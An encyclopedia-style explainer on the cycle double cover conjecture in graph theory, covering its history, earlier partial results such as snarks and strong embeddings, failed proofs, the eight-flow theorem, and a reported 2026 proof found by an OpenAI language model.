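# The 2026 AI proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture

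## What the conjecture says and what OpenAI announced

The cycle double cover conjecture is a statement in graph theory, the mathematical study of networks of points and lines. It concerns networks without a "bridge", a line whose removal would cut one part of the network off from another. According to the conjecture, one can choose closed routes in any such network so that together they run along each line exactly twice. Mathematicians had discussed the question before it appeared in print in the 1970s. On 10 July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a three-page proof that its language model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had found in just under an hour. The mathematician Johannes Carmesin confirmed that the proof is correct in *The cycle double cover theorem*, and several groups have formalized it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

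### Graphs, cycles and bridges

A graph is a finite set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. Two edges may join the same pair of vertices. A cycle is a route that returns to its starting vertex without repeating any other vertex or any edge. Formally, it is a connected piece of the graph in which each vertex has exactly two edges. Two edges that join the same pair of vertices form a cycle of length two, but going along one edge and back is not a cycle because it repeats the edge.

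These definitions follow *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*, the text that OpenAI gave the model. The prompt excludes loops, which are edges that start and end at the same vertex. This doesn't affect whether the conjecture is true, because a loop is a cycle by itself and can be put on the list twice. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, an exposition for advanced undergraduates, allows loops and handles them this way.

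A cycle double cover is a list of cycles in which every edge of the graph occurs exactly twice. One example uses the graph K4, which has four vertices, numbered 1 to 4, and an edge between every two of them. Its six edges form the skeleton of a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron's four triangular faces give a cycle double cover because each edge borders exactly two faces. Oum mentions another double cover of K4, made up of the three cycles that visit all four vertices: P is 1-2-3-4-1, Q is 1-2-4-3-1, and R is 1-3-2-4-1.

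| Edge of K4 | Triangles through it | Four-edge cycles through it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 123, 124 | P, Q |
| 1–3 | 123, 134 | Q, R |
| 1–4 | 124, 134 | P, R |
| 2–3 | 123, 234 | P, R |
| 2–4 | 124, 234 | Q, R |
| 3–4 | 134, 234 | P, Q |

MathWorld's *Cycle Double Cover* uses the example of a cube, which works the same way as the tetrahedron. Its six square faces have 24 sides in all, two for each of the 12 edges. The faces of any convex solid also cover each edge twice. Graphs that can't be drawn on a sphere without crossings are harder because they don't have such faces, so one has to find the cycles some other way.

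The list may have to contain the same cycle more than once. Carmesin's example is the bowtie, two triangles that share a single vertex. Its only cycles are the two triangles, so its only double cover contains each of them twice.

The conjecture requires each edge to be covered twice because some graphs have no list of cycles that covers each edge exactly once. A cycle that passes through a vertex uses two of the edges there, so such a list can exist only if every vertex has an even number of edges. In K4, every vertex has three. Covering each edge twice removes this obstacle, since twice any number is even.

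The one remaining obstacle is a bridge, which is an edge whose deletion increases the number of connected pieces of the graph. If an edge between vertices u and v lies on a cycle, the rest of that cycle still connects u to v after the edge is deleted, so the edge is not a bridge. A bridge therefore lies on no cycle, and no list of cycles can cover it twice. For example, if two separate triangles are joined by a single edge, the triangles are the only cycles, and neither contains that edge.

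Conversely, if deleting an edge leaves its two ends connected, a path between them forms a cycle with that edge. Every edge of a bridgeless graph therefore lies on at least one cycle, and choosing such a cycle for each edge covers every edge at least once. But some edges can be covered once and others five times. The conjecture is that every bridgeless graph has a collection of cycles that covers each edge exactly twice.

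In a cubic graph, such as K4 or the cube, exactly three edges meet at every vertex. If the edges at a vertex are a, b and c, the cycles of a double cover must pass through the vertex three times, once along a and b, once along b and c, and once along a and c, since no other combination uses each edge twice. By a standard reduction, it is enough to prove the conjecture for cubic graphs.

An even subgraph is a set of edges that meets every vertex an even number of times (possibly zero). Such a set always splits into cycles that share no edges. A walk along its edges that never reuses one can leave every vertex it enters, except perhaps its starting point, because each vertex meets an even number of edges. The walk must therefore eventually return to a vertex it has already visited, which closes a cycle. Removing that cycle leaves an even set, so the process can be repeated until no edges are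 left.

It is therefore enough to find a double cover by even subgraphs, and OpenAI's model solved the conjecture in this form. If each even subgraph in the cover has its own colour, every edge gets two colours. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (Geelen, 2026) states the task as giving each edge a pair of colours so that every colour occurs an even number of times at each vertex. In K4, with one colour per triangle, the edges at vertex 1 get the pairs {123, 124}, {123, 134} and {124, 134}, so each of these three colours occurs twice there.

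Terminology varies by author. Oum calls even subgraphs "Eulerian". Hušek and Šámal (2026), in *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers*, call them "cycles" and use "circuit" for what is called a cycle here. Older texts also often use "circuit".

### Who asked the question

OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* credits the problem in its abstract to Tutte, to Itai and Rodeh, to Szekeres and to Seymour. Three of these attributions rest on publications from the 1970s. George Szekeres stated the conjecture for cubic graphs in a 1973 paper on "polyhedral decompositions", and Paul Seymour stated it for all bridgeless graphs in 1979. According to the histories that Oum follows, they did so independently. The *Cycles* entry in Open Problem Garden, an online collection of unsolved problems, names only Szekeres and Seymour.

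In 1978, Itai and Rodeh asked for a family of cycles that contains every edge once or twice. This is equivalent to asking for a cycle double cover, although it looks weaker. Each cycle through a vertex uses two edges there, so the total number of uses at the vertex is even. Edges covered twice contribute an even number to that total, so the number of edges covered once is also even. The edges covered once therefore form an even subgraph, which can be split into cycles. Adding these cycles to the family covers every edge exactly twice.

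OpenAI's reference for the attribution to William Tutte, a founder of modern graph theory, is a private letter he wrote on 22 July 1987 to the Austrian graph theorist Herbert Fleischner, who had asked him where the conjecture came from. *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) prints the whole letter. In it, Tutte did not claim the conjecture as his own. He too had been "puzzled to find an original reference", and he thought the question was "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". He could not remember mentioning it in his own writings. He wrote that the closest he had come was a 1948 paper on drawing graphs on surfaces, in which he found double covers for cubic graphs whose edges can be coloured with three colours so that all three meet at every vertex.

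In Vienna some time before 2010, Fleischner asked Cun-Quan Zhang, who has written two books on the subject, how long the conjecture had been open. Zhang guessed about 30 years. Fleischner then took the original letter out of a folder and gave him a photocopy. Fleischner died in October 2025, nine months before the proof appeared.

Zhang published the letter to correct the newspapers. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* both give the age as 50 years, while Zhang puts it at at least 80. The conjecture has been in print for fifty-odd years, counting from Szekeres. Zhang's figure is an inference and slightly generous, since the paper Tutte mentioned is 78 years old and the letter does not date the conversations. Tutte may have had the general question in mind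 when he proved his special cases, which would fit what he told Fleischner, but he did not write that he had. Still, the letter makes it very likely that the problem is much older than 1973, and who first posed it is unknown.

### The announcement

OpenAI opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026 (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The general release followed on 9 July, the date given on both the launch page (OpenAI, *GPT‑5.6*, 2026) and the safety report (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). The family has three models, of which Sol is the largest. "Ultra" is a setting, not a fourth model, and runs several copies of the model on a task in parallel, four by default.

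On Friday, 10 July, Ethan Knight, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had made GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generally available "yesterday" and was now sharing a proof that the model had produced "using 64 subagents in just under one hour". *GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra Solves 50-Year Graph Theory Problem* (King of Computer Media, 2026) reprinted the post. A subagent is a separate instance of the model that works on part of a task and reports to a coordinating instance. The run used sixteen times as many subagents as a customer gets by default when switching the setting on. Knight released the prompt along with the proof.

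OpenAI released the model on Thursday, 9 July, and announced the proof on Friday, 10 July, though sources differ by a day on some of the dates. Scientific American put the model's full public release on the Friday, together with the proof. OpenAI's launch page dates the release to Thursday, with a gradual rollout over the following 24 hours, which probably explains the discrepancy. MathWorld dates the paper 9 July, and Hušek and Šámal's bibliography gives the same date for both the paper and OpenAI's Lean repository. The simplest reading is that OpenAI prepared the files by launch day and made them public the day after.

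The paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author. According to a short statement of AI use at the end of the introduction, the proof is "entirely due to GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra", and OpenAI wrote it up with Codex, its coding tool, running GPT-5.6 Sol, another configuration of the same model. Scientific American's headline less precisely credits "ChatGPT" with the proof. The word "entirely" in the statement refers to finding the argument. People at OpenAI chose the problem and wrote the prompt, which included exact definitions and directions for managing the search, and the argument starts from theorems that human mathematicians proved decades ago.

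### The idea of the proof

In the 1970s, François Jaeger and P. A. Kilpatrick independently showed that every edge of a bridgeless cubic graph can be given a string of three bits, never 000, so that the three strings at each vertex add up to 000 (bit by bit, without carrying). The strings at a vertex can be used to give each of its three edges a pair of colours, where the colours are the eight possible strings and each colour appears on either none or two of the edges. However, an edge may get different pairs from its two ends. OpenAI proves by linear algebra that it is always possible to choose a string for each vertex so that adding it to all the colours there makes the two ends of every edge agree. The edges with any given colour then form an even subgraph, and since every edge has two colours, the eight subgraphs together cover every edge exactly twice.

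## Partial results before 2026 and where they stopped

By the 1980s mathematicians had proved the conjecture for several large classes of graphs, and they knew exactly which graphs were left. The proofs for two of these classes take only a few lines.

### Planar and 3-edge-colourable graphs

A graph is planar if it can be drawn on a sphere without edges crossing. The drawing divides the sphere into faces, and every edge has a face on each side. If the graph stays connected no matter which single vertex is deleted, every face is bounded by a cycle, and these cycles form a cycle double cover, as they do for the tetrahedron.

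Other bridgeless planar graphs need one more step. In a drawing of the bowtie, the boundary of the outer face runs around both triangles and passes through their shared vertex twice, so it is not a cycle. The solution is to split the graph at such vertices into its blocks, the largest connected pieces that removing a single vertex cannot disconnect, and use the face boundaries of each block. For the bowtie, this gives each triangle twice, once as the boundary of its inner face and once as the boundary of its outer face. OpenAI credits the observation to a 1985 survey by Jaeger.

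A cubic graph is 3-edge-colourable if one can colour its edges red, blue and green so that every vertex has one edge of each colour. The edges of any two colours then form a set of disjoint cycles, because exactly two of them meet at each vertex. Each colour belongs to two of the three pairs, so the cycles from all three pairs cover every edge exactly twice.

In K4, for example, edges 1–2 and 3–4 can be coloured red, 1–3 and 2–4 blue, and 1–4 and 2–3 green. The red and blue edges together form the cycle Q from the table above, red and green form P, and blue and green form R. OpenAI credits this argument to Szekeres's 1973 paper, although Tutte had found double covers for the same graphs about 25 years earlier.

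Graphs that stay connected after any three edges are deleted also have double covers. *Cycle double cover conjecture* (mdevos, 2007), an entry in Open Problem Garden, explains that this follows from a theorem of Jaeger about flows, the subject of the next section. The theorem applies to no cubic graph, because deleting the three edges at a vertex cuts that vertex off.

### Why cubic graphs are enough

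Suppose the conjecture were false, and let G be a counterexample with as few edges as possible. Every bridgeless graph with fewer edges then has a double cover. If G were not cubic, one could shrink it, take a double cover of the smaller graph, and turn that cover into a double cover of G, which is a contradiction. Oum does this in two steps, for a connected graph without loops.

The first step shows that no two edges separate G. Suppose that deleting two edges e and f cuts G into two sides. Contract e, which means shrinking it until its two ends become a single vertex w. This creates no bridge, so the smaller graph has a double cover. The two sides now meet only at w and along f. A cycle that crosses from one side to the other along f must come back through w, while every other cycle stays on one side. Now pull w apart again and insert e into the two cycles that contain f. Every edge of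 G, including e, then lies on exactly two cycles of the list. (If e and f join the same two vertices, contracting e turns f into a loop. In that case one replaces the two copies of the loop by two copies of the cycle formed by e and f.)

So at least three edges meet at every vertex of G. The second step rules out four or more. Suppose a vertex v has at least four edges, two of which lead to vertices a and b. "Splitting off" these two edges means deleting them and joining a to b by a new edge. This leaves one edge fewer, but it might create a bridge. By a lemma of Fleischner, we can avoid this if v has three edges, leading to a, b and c, whose deletion leaves the graph connected. Splitting off at least one of the two pairs, the edges to a and b or the edges to b and c, then gives a connected, bridgeless graph.

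Oum shows that G always has three such edges at v. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without containing a cycle. If G without v is connected, adding one edge at v to a spanning tree of that smaller graph gives a spanning tree of G that leaves out at least three edges at v. If deleting v breaks G into several pieces, each piece has at least three edges to v. A spanning tree of G needs only one of them per piece, so it can leave out at least two per piece, or at least four in all.

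After the split, the smaller graph has a double cover. If the new edge joins a and b, we replace it with the path from a through v to b in both cycles that contain it. If one of these cycles already passed through v, it now does so twice and splits there into two cycles. The result is a double cover of G, which is a contradiction, so G must be cubic.

In *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers Part I*, Kintali (2026) gives a more direct reduction that needs neither a smallest counterexample nor Fleischner's lemma. Kintali replaces each vertex with a ring that has one new vertex for each edge at the old vertex, and attaches each of those edges to its own new vertex. (For a vertex with two edges, the ring is a pair of parallel edges.) Every new vertex has two ring edges and one old edge, so the new graph is cubic. If the original graph has m edges, the new graph has 2m vertices and 3m edges.

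The new graph has no bridge, because every edge lies on a cycle. Each ring edge lies on its ring, and each old edge lies on a cycle of the original graph, which becomes a cycle of the new graph when rerouted part of the way around each ring it meets. Shrinking each ring back to a point turns a double cover of the new graph into a double cover of the original. Each cycle that used old edges becomes a closed route that repeats no edge but may visit a vertex several times. Such a route splits into cycles, and together these cycles still cover each old edge exactly twice.

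The ring construction makes the graph bigger, so it gives no information about the smallest counterexample. Much of the later work used Fleischner's lemma because it does provide such information.

### Snarks

A smallest counterexample to the conjecture would be cubic. Cubic graphs that are 3-edge-colourable have cycle double covers, so the counterexample would have to be a snark, a bridgeless cubic graph with no 3-edge-colouring.

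Some authors add further conditions to the definition. Chan (2009), in *A survey of the cycle double cover conjecture*, also rules out parallel edges and any three edges that separate the graph, unless they cut off a single vertex. G meets these conditions too. If three edges separated it into two larger parts, we could contract each part in turn to a single vertex and take double covers of the two smaller graphs. In any double cover, each pair of edges at a cubic vertex lies on exactly one cycle, so the two covers would fit together along the cut.

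In *Generation and Properties of Snarks*, Brinkmann, Goedgebeur and colleagues (2012) generated all snarks with up to 36 vertices, using a definition that also excludes cycles shorter than five edges. They found one with 10 vertices, none with 12, 14 or 16, two with 18 and 60,167,732 with 36. Snarks are still rare, making up only about one in 230,000 of the cubic graphs with 28 vertices and no cycle shorter than five edges.

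The Petersen graph has 10 vertices. Its edges form an outer pentagon 0-1-2-3-4-0, an inner five-pointed star 5-7-9-6-8-5 and five spokes, 0–5, 1–6, 2–7, 3–8 and 4–9. It has no 3-edge-colouring, because deleting any five edges that together meet every vertex once leaves two cycles of length five. In a 3-edge-colouring, the edges of each colour would be such a set, and deleting them would leave cycles that alternate between the other two colours and so have even length.

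Jaeger showed that colourings and small double covers are closely linked. A k-cycle double cover consists of at most k even subgraphs that together contain every edge exactly twice. For a cubic graph without loops, the following are equivalent:

1. The graph is 3-edge-colourable.
2. It has a 3-cycle double cover.
3. It has a 4-cycle double cover.

The colour pairs above show that a colouring gives a 3-cycle double cover, which is also a 4-cycle double cover because four is only an upper limit.

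A double cover by four even subgraphs, C₁, C₂, C₃ and C₄, gives a double cover by three, namely the symmetric differences of C₁ with each of the others. The symmetric difference of two subgraphs consists of the edges that lie in exactly one of them, and it is even if both subgraphs are. An edge in C₁ and C₂ is missing from the first difference but lies in the other two. An edge in C₂ and C₃ lies in the first two differences but not the third. The other cases are similar, so every edge again occurs exactly twice. In K4, the symmetric differences of triangle 123 with triangles 134, 234 and 124 are P, Q and R respectively, so this operation turns one double cover in the table into the other.

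Three even subgraphs give a colouring if each edge is assigned the number of the one subgraph that doesn't contain it. The three edges at each vertex appear six times across the subgraphs. Each subgraph contains either none or two of these edges, so each must contain two and leave out one. The three edges therefore get different numbers.

The Petersen graph therefore needs at least five even subgraphs. These five cycles are enough:

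| Cycle | Number of edges |
|---|---|
| 0-1-2-7-5-0 | 5 |
| 0-1-6-9-4-0 | 5 |
| 0-4-3-8-5-0 | 5 |
| 2-3-8-6-9-7-2 | 6 |
| 1-2-3-4-9-7-5-8-6-1 | 9 |

The cycle lengths add up to 30, twice the number of edges in the Petersen graph. The conjecture holds for this graph even though the colouring argument fails. A general proof had to allow at least five even subgraphs, and OpenAI's proof allows eight.

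### Graphs without a Petersen subdivision

The most far-reaching of the earlier theorems also stops at the Petersen graph. It concerns a more general problem, where each edge has a given non-negative whole number and the goal is to find a list of cycles that contains each edge exactly that many times.

The numbers must meet two conditions. Dividing the vertices into two groups gives a cut, the set of edges between the groups. A cycle crosses a cut an even number of times, so the numbers on the cut must have an even sum. A cycle that crosses along one edge must also return along another, so no edge can have more than half of the cut's total. In *Graphs with the circuit cover property*, Alspach, Goddyn and Zhang (1994) proved that these conditions are sufficient for every choice of numbers exactly when the graph contains no subdivision of the Petersen graph, meaning a copy in which paths may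 replace edges.

If every edge of a bridgeless graph is assigned the number 2, both conditions hold, because every cut has at least two edges. Every bridgeless graph without a Petersen subdivision therefore has a cycle double cover. According to Zhang, he and Alspach had announced the cubic case in 1986.

The Petersen graph shows why the theorem needs the exception. If the edges of the outer pentagon and the inner star are labelled 1 and the spokes 2, the conditions hold, but no list of cycles uses each edge exactly as many times as its label requires. At each vertex the spoke must be used twice and the other two edges once each, so every cycle through the vertex uses the spoke and one of the others. Each cycle would therefore repeat the pattern outer edge, spoke, inner edge, spoke, so its length would be a multiple of four. The Petersen graph has ten vertices and no cycle of length four,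 so every cycle on the list would have length eight. But the lengths must add up to 20, the sum of the labels, and 20 is not a multiple of eight.

So no double cover of the Petersen graph contains both the outer pentagon and the inner star, since the rest of the cover would be a list of this kind. Building a double cover one cycle at a time can therefore fail even in a graph that has a double cover, because two harmless-looking choices can make it impossible to finish.

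### Drawing graphs on other surfaces

Since planar graphs get their double covers from a drawing on the sphere, an obvious idea is to draw other graphs on other surfaces. Every graph can be drawn without crossings on a sphere with enough handles. A sphere with one handle is a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

This "proof" fails because the boundary of a face need not be a cycle. In his 2012 book *Circuit Double Cover of Graphs*, Zhang makes finding the flaw the first exercise and illustrates it with K4 on a torus. If all the faces of a drawing on a torus are discs, the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is zero. K4 has four vertices and six edges, so such a drawing of K4 has two faces. Each edge has two sides, so the boundaries of the two faces have a total length of 12. No cycle in K4 has more than four edges, so the boundaries cannot both be cycles.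 In fact, some face lies on both sides of the same edge.

A strong embedding is a drawing in which every face is a disc bounded by a cycle. The strong embedding conjecture states that every 2-connected graph (a connected graph that no single vertex separates) has a strong embedding on some surface. Ellingham and Zha (cited below) attribute it to Haggard, while Zhang's book calls it folklore that may go back to Tutte in the mid-1960s. It implies the cycle double cover conjecture, because the face boundaries from strong embeddings of a bridgeless graph's blocks together form a cycle double cover.

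For cubic graphs the converse also holds. Gluing a disc onto each cycle of a double cover produces a surface, because exactly two discs meet along every edge and the discs close up around every vertex. At a vertex with edges a, b and c, they fill the corners between a and b, b and c, and c and a, like three slices of a pie. For the five cycles of the Petersen graph, the number of vertices minus edges plus discs is 10 − 15 + 5 = 0, and the surface is a torus.

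When a vertex has more than three edges, the discs around it can form separate groups that meet only at that vertex. For example, gluing two discs to each triangle of the bowtie produces two spheres that touch at a point, which is not a surface. So a double cover of a general graph doesn't always give a strong embedding.

Topology didn't produce a proof largely because the unsolved cases were cubic, and for cubic graphs the two conjectures are equivalent. A topological way to choose the right surface would have helped. One natural candidate was the surface with the fewest handles on which the graph can be embedded. In 1979 Seymour recorded a folklore conjecture, "probably due to Tutte", that this surface always works, but counterexamples were known by the late 1970s.

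Mohar (2009), in *Strong embeddings of minimum genus*, showed that a strong embedding can need many more handles than other embeddings of the same graph. For every n he constructed a cubic graph with 18n − 6 vertices that embeds on a torus but has no strong embedding on an orientable surface with fewer than n handles. Deleting a certain edge makes the graph planar, and 3n − 1 nested cycles then separate the ends of that edge. In a strong embedding, a face next to the edge must cross all of these cycles. Each crossing prevents some face of the planar drawing from remaining a face, and every third such face forces another handle.

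In *Orientable embeddings and orientable cycle double covers of projective-planar graphs*, Ellingham and Zha (2009) proved that every 2-connected cubic graph that fits on the projective plane (the simplest one-sided surface) has a strong embedding on some two-sided surface. But they noted that few graphs in general were known to have strong embeddings, and Zhang's book reports "little progress" in this direction. In September 2025, *On 3-Connected Cubic Planar Graphs and their Strong Embeddings on Orientable Surfaces* still listed the version for two-sided surfaces as a long-standing open problem.

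### Closing in on a smallest counterexample

Another line of work tried to show that a smallest counterexample would need so many special properties that it couldn't exist. Much of it concerned girth, the length of a graph's shortest cycle. A smallest counterexample can't contain a short cycle if replacing that cycle with something smaller gives a graph whose double covers all extend back to the original. Goddyn proved in the 1980s that a smallest counterexample has girth at least 10. Huck raised this to 12 in 2000, using a computer to check the cases.

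Mohar used Huck's bound to prove the conjecture for all graphs that fit on a sphere with at most 16 handles. A cubic graph of girth 12 has at least 126 vertices, and each face in a drawing of it has at least 12 sides. This leaves so few faces that the surface must have at least 17 handles. The argument works because the replacements can be chosen so that the graph still fits on the same surface.

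In 1996, according to Chan's survey, Martin Kochol constructed snarks of arbitrarily large girth, disproving Jaeger and Swart's conjecture that the girth of snarks is bounded. This method might eventually have solved the problem if they had been right, but no finite list of replaceable cycles can cover every snark, because some snarks have only cycles longer than those on the list.

Zhang's book lists other properties that a smallest counterexample must have:

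- It contains a subdivision of the Petersen graph.
- It has no path that visits every vertex exactly once.
- Any set of disjoint cycles that together visit every vertex includes at least six of odd length.
- Deleting any edge, and merging the two remaining edges at each of its ends into one, leaves a graph that is still not 3-edge-colourable.

Brinkmann and colleagues call snarks with the last property strong snarks. They found none with fewer than 34 vertices, seven with 34, and 25 with 36.

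Their search tested statements stronger than the conjecture itself. Huck's bound had already ruled out counterexamples to the conjecture among graphs that small. One of the stronger statements was the strong cycle double cover conjecture, that every cycle in a bridgeless graph belongs to some cycle double cover. It held for every snark they generated. From this they deduced that a bridgeless cubic graph with n vertices has a cycle double cover if it has a cycle of length at least n − 10.

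Brinkmann and colleagues also refuted eight published conjectures. In one of them, Bill Jackson had suggested that any set of disjoint cycles in a sufficiently well-connected cubic graph is part of some double cover, with the Petersen graph as the only exception. They found 12 more exceptions with 34 vertices and 44 with 36. They concluded that the smallest snarks had given people some misleading intuitions.

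### Proofs that failed

There have also been wrong proofs of the conjecture, including a tempting one in Zhang's second exercise. It replaces every edge with two parallel copies, so that every vertex has an even number of edges, and then splits the resulting graph into cycles, which together use each original edge twice. This fails because the two copies of an edge can form a cycle by themselves, which in the original graph is a walk along the edge and back, not a cycle.

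*A Constructive Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Souza, February 2012) announced an algorithm that would build a double cover in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. A commenter, mdevos, pointed out that the Petersen graph appeared to contradict the paper's second theorem and that one of its lemmas had an unresolved problem. *On The Cycle Double Cover Problem* (January 2012) claimed to prove both the conjecture and its strong version, and *Weak embedding theorem and a proof of cycle double cover* (2017) claimed another proof. Neither paper convinced graph theorists that the problem was solved.

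Clarke (2014), in *Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, tried induction on the number of edges. Clarke claimed that after adding an edge to a bridgeless graph, one can always rearrange an existing double cover to include it. Clarke posted the paper in January 2014 and withdrew it in March.

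## Nowhere-zero flows and the eight-flow theorem

OpenAI's proof starts from a 1970s theorem about flows. A flow on a graph gives each edge a direction and a number, the amount that runs along the edge as if it were a pipe, so that the total entering each vertex equals the total leaving it. A negative number means the flow runs against the chosen direction, so reversing an edge and changing the sign of its number gives the same flow.

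Putting 0 on every edge always gives a flow, so the interesting flows are the nowhere-zero ones, in which no edge has the value 0. A nowhere-zero k-flow uses only the integers ±1, ±2, ..., ±(k − 1). For example, sending two units around the cycle 1-2-3-4-1 and one unit around 1-2-4-3-1 gives a nowhere-zero 4-flow on K4. The edge from 1 to 2 carries 3 units, the edges from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 1 carry 2 each, and the other three carry 1 each.

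In any flow, the total amount entering a group of vertices equals the total amount leaving it. If a single edge joins the group to the rest of the graph, that edge must carry 0. A graph with a bridge therefore has no nowhere-zero flow, just as it has no cycle double cover.

Tutte came to flows through map colouring. When a bridgeless graph is drawn on a sphere, its faces can be numbered so that any two that share an edge have different numbers. Each edge then gets the number of the face on its left minus the number of the face on its right. These differences cancel around each vertex, so they form a flow, and none of them is 0. Graphs that don't fit on a sphere have no such faces, but they can still have flows. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Chromatic Polynomials* (1954), Tutte conjectured that some fixed k works for every bridgeless graph. Open Problem Garden notes that it is far from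 obvious that such a number exists.

### Only the size of the group matters

The values of a flow can come from any abelian group, not just the integers. An abelian group is a set whose elements one can add and subtract, where the order of addition doesn't matter. One example is the integers modulo k, where only the remainder after division by k counts. Tutte proved that a graph has a nowhere-zero flow with values in a given abelian group of k elements exactly when it has a nowhere-zero k-flow. Therefore, if two abelian groups have the same number of elements, the same graphs have nowhere-zero flows with values in each.

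Šámal (2019), in *Flows and cycles in graphs*, a set of lecture notes, proves this in two steps. The first is to count the nowhere-zero flows on a graph G with values in a group A. Choose an edge e that is not a loop, and contract it. Every nowhere-zero flow on the contracted graph extends to G in exactly one way, because the balance at one end of e determines the value of e. That value may be 0, in which case the other values form a nowhere-zero flow on G with e deleted. Writing N for the number of nowhere-zero flows, G/e for the contracted graph and G − e for the graph without e, we get

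N(G) = N(G/e) − N(G − e).

A loop can take any nonzero value, since its flow leaves and enters the same vertex, so deleting a loop divides N by the number of nonzero elements of A. A graph with no edges has exactly one flow. Repeating these steps until no edges are left gives N(G), and the calculation uses only the size of A. For a group of n elements, N(K4) = (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3), which is 0 for n = 3, 6 for n = 4 and 210 for n = 8.

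The second step relates flows modulo k to integer flows. Taking remainders turns a nowhere-zero k-flow into a nowhere-zero flow modulo k. For the converse, replace each remainder with the corresponding integer from 1 to k − 1. The amounts entering and leaving a vertex may now differ, but only by a multiple of k. If more leaves a vertex a than enters it, some directed path leads from a to a vertex b where more enters than leaves. Otherwise, more would leave the set of all vertices reachable from a than enter it, which is impossible because no edge leads out of that set.

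We now reverse every edge on the path from a to b and replace its value s with k − s. This doesn't change the flow modulo k, and it brings a and b each k closer to balance without affecting any other vertex. After finitely many such changes, every vertex balances.

A graph that has a nowhere-zero flow over one finite abelian group also has one over any larger finite abelian group, because every nowhere-zero k-flow is also a nowhere-zero (k + 1)-flow.

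### Arithmetic with three bits

OpenAI's proof uses the group F₂³, whose eight elements are the three-bit strings from 000 to 111. Addition works position by position without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. For example, 101 + 110 = 011. Adding any string to itself gives 000, so every element is its own negative.

This makes the directions of the edges irrelevant, since reversing an edge would normally change the sign of its label but here leaves it the same. If the outgoing and incoming labels at a vertex have the same sum, then adding the incoming sum to both sides shows that all the labels at the vertex add up to 000. An F₂³-flow is therefore a labelling of the edges in which the labels at each vertex add up to 000.

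The labels at a vertex sum to 0 in the first position exactly when an even number of them have a 1 there. So the edges with a 1 in the first position form an even subgraph, and the same is true for the second and third positions. Conversely, any three even subgraphs define an F₂³-flow, which is nowhere-zero exactly when every edge belongs to at least one of the three.

With two bits instead of three, a nowhere-zero flow on a cubic graph is the same thing as a 3-edge-colouring. The only nonzero labels are 01, 10 and 11, and three of them add up to 00 only if they are all different. Two bits are therefore not enough for a snark, which has no 3-edge-colouring.

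### The eight-flow theorem

According to the eight-flow theorem, every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero F₂³-flow. Kilpatrick and Jaeger proved it independently, Kilpatrick in a 1975 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Tutte's First Colour-Cycle Conjecture*, and Jaeger in papers of 1976 and 1979. The theorem confirmed Tutte's conjecture that there is a fixed k for which every bridgeless graph has a nowhere-zero k-flow.

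The main case is 3-edge-connected graphs, which stay connected when any one or two edges are deleted. A smallest counterexample to the cycle double cover conjecture would be 3-edge-connected. The proof finds three spanning trees and uses each to build an even subgraph.

Let T be a spanning tree of G. Each edge outside T forms exactly one cycle with edges of T. Let F be the set of edges that lie on an odd number of these cycles. F is even, because combining even subgraphs in this way gives an even subgraph. Each edge outside T lies only on its own cycle, so F contains every edge outside T and possibly some edges of T.

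A single tree can therefore leave some of its own edges uncovered. Three trees T₁, T₂ and T₃ are enough if no edge belongs to all three, since every edge is then outside at least one of them. Kilpatrick and Jaeger both found such trees with a theorem of Jack Edmonds about matroids, structures that generalize the cycles and trees of a graph. Oum retells a simpler argument that Jaeger published in 1988:

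1. Add a parallel copy of every edge of G. At least three edges of G join any group of vertices to the rest, so at least six edges do so in the doubled graph.
2. Find three spanning trees of the doubled graph that have no edges in common.
3. Replace any copies in these trees with the original edges. This gives three spanning trees of G. Each original edge had only two versions, and each version was in at most one tree, so no edge of G is in all three trees.

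The second step uses a theorem that Tutte and Crispin Nash-Williams proved separately in 1961. A graph has t spanning trees with no edges in common exactly when, for every division of its vertices into m groups, at least t(m − 1) edges join different groups. The condition is necessary because each tree needs at least m − 1 edges to connect the groups. In the doubled graph, at least six edges leave each group. Adding over the m groups counts each edge between groups twice, so there are at least 3m such edges, more than the 3(m − 1) the theorem requires for three trees.

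Doubling every edge of a cubic graph gives it just enough edges for three edge-disjoint spanning trees. On n vertices, these trees need 3n − 3 edges in total. The original graph has 3n/2 edges, and the doubled graph has 3n, three more than necessary.

The three trees give three even subgraphs F₁, F₂ and F₃. Each edge gets a three-bit label whose i-th bit is 1 if the edge is in Fᵢ and 0 otherwise. The labels at every vertex add up to 000 modulo 2 because the subgraphs are even. No label is 000, because every edge is outside at least one of the trees and so belongs to the corresponding subgraph.

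In K4, we can let T₁ consist of the three edges at vertex 1, T₂ of those at vertex 2 and T₃ of those at vertex 3. The even subgraphs are then the triangles 234, 134 and 124.

| Edge of K4 | Trees that contain it | Even subgraphs that contain it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | T₁, T₂ | F₃ | 001 |
| 1–3 | T₁, T₃ | F₂ | 010 |
| 1–4 | T₁ | F₂, F₃ | 011 |
| 2–3 | T₂, T₃ | F₁ | 100 |
| 2–4 | T₂ | F₁, F₃ | 101 |
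| 3–4 | T₃ | F₁, F₂ | 110 |

At vertex 4, for instance, 011 + 101 + 110 = 000.

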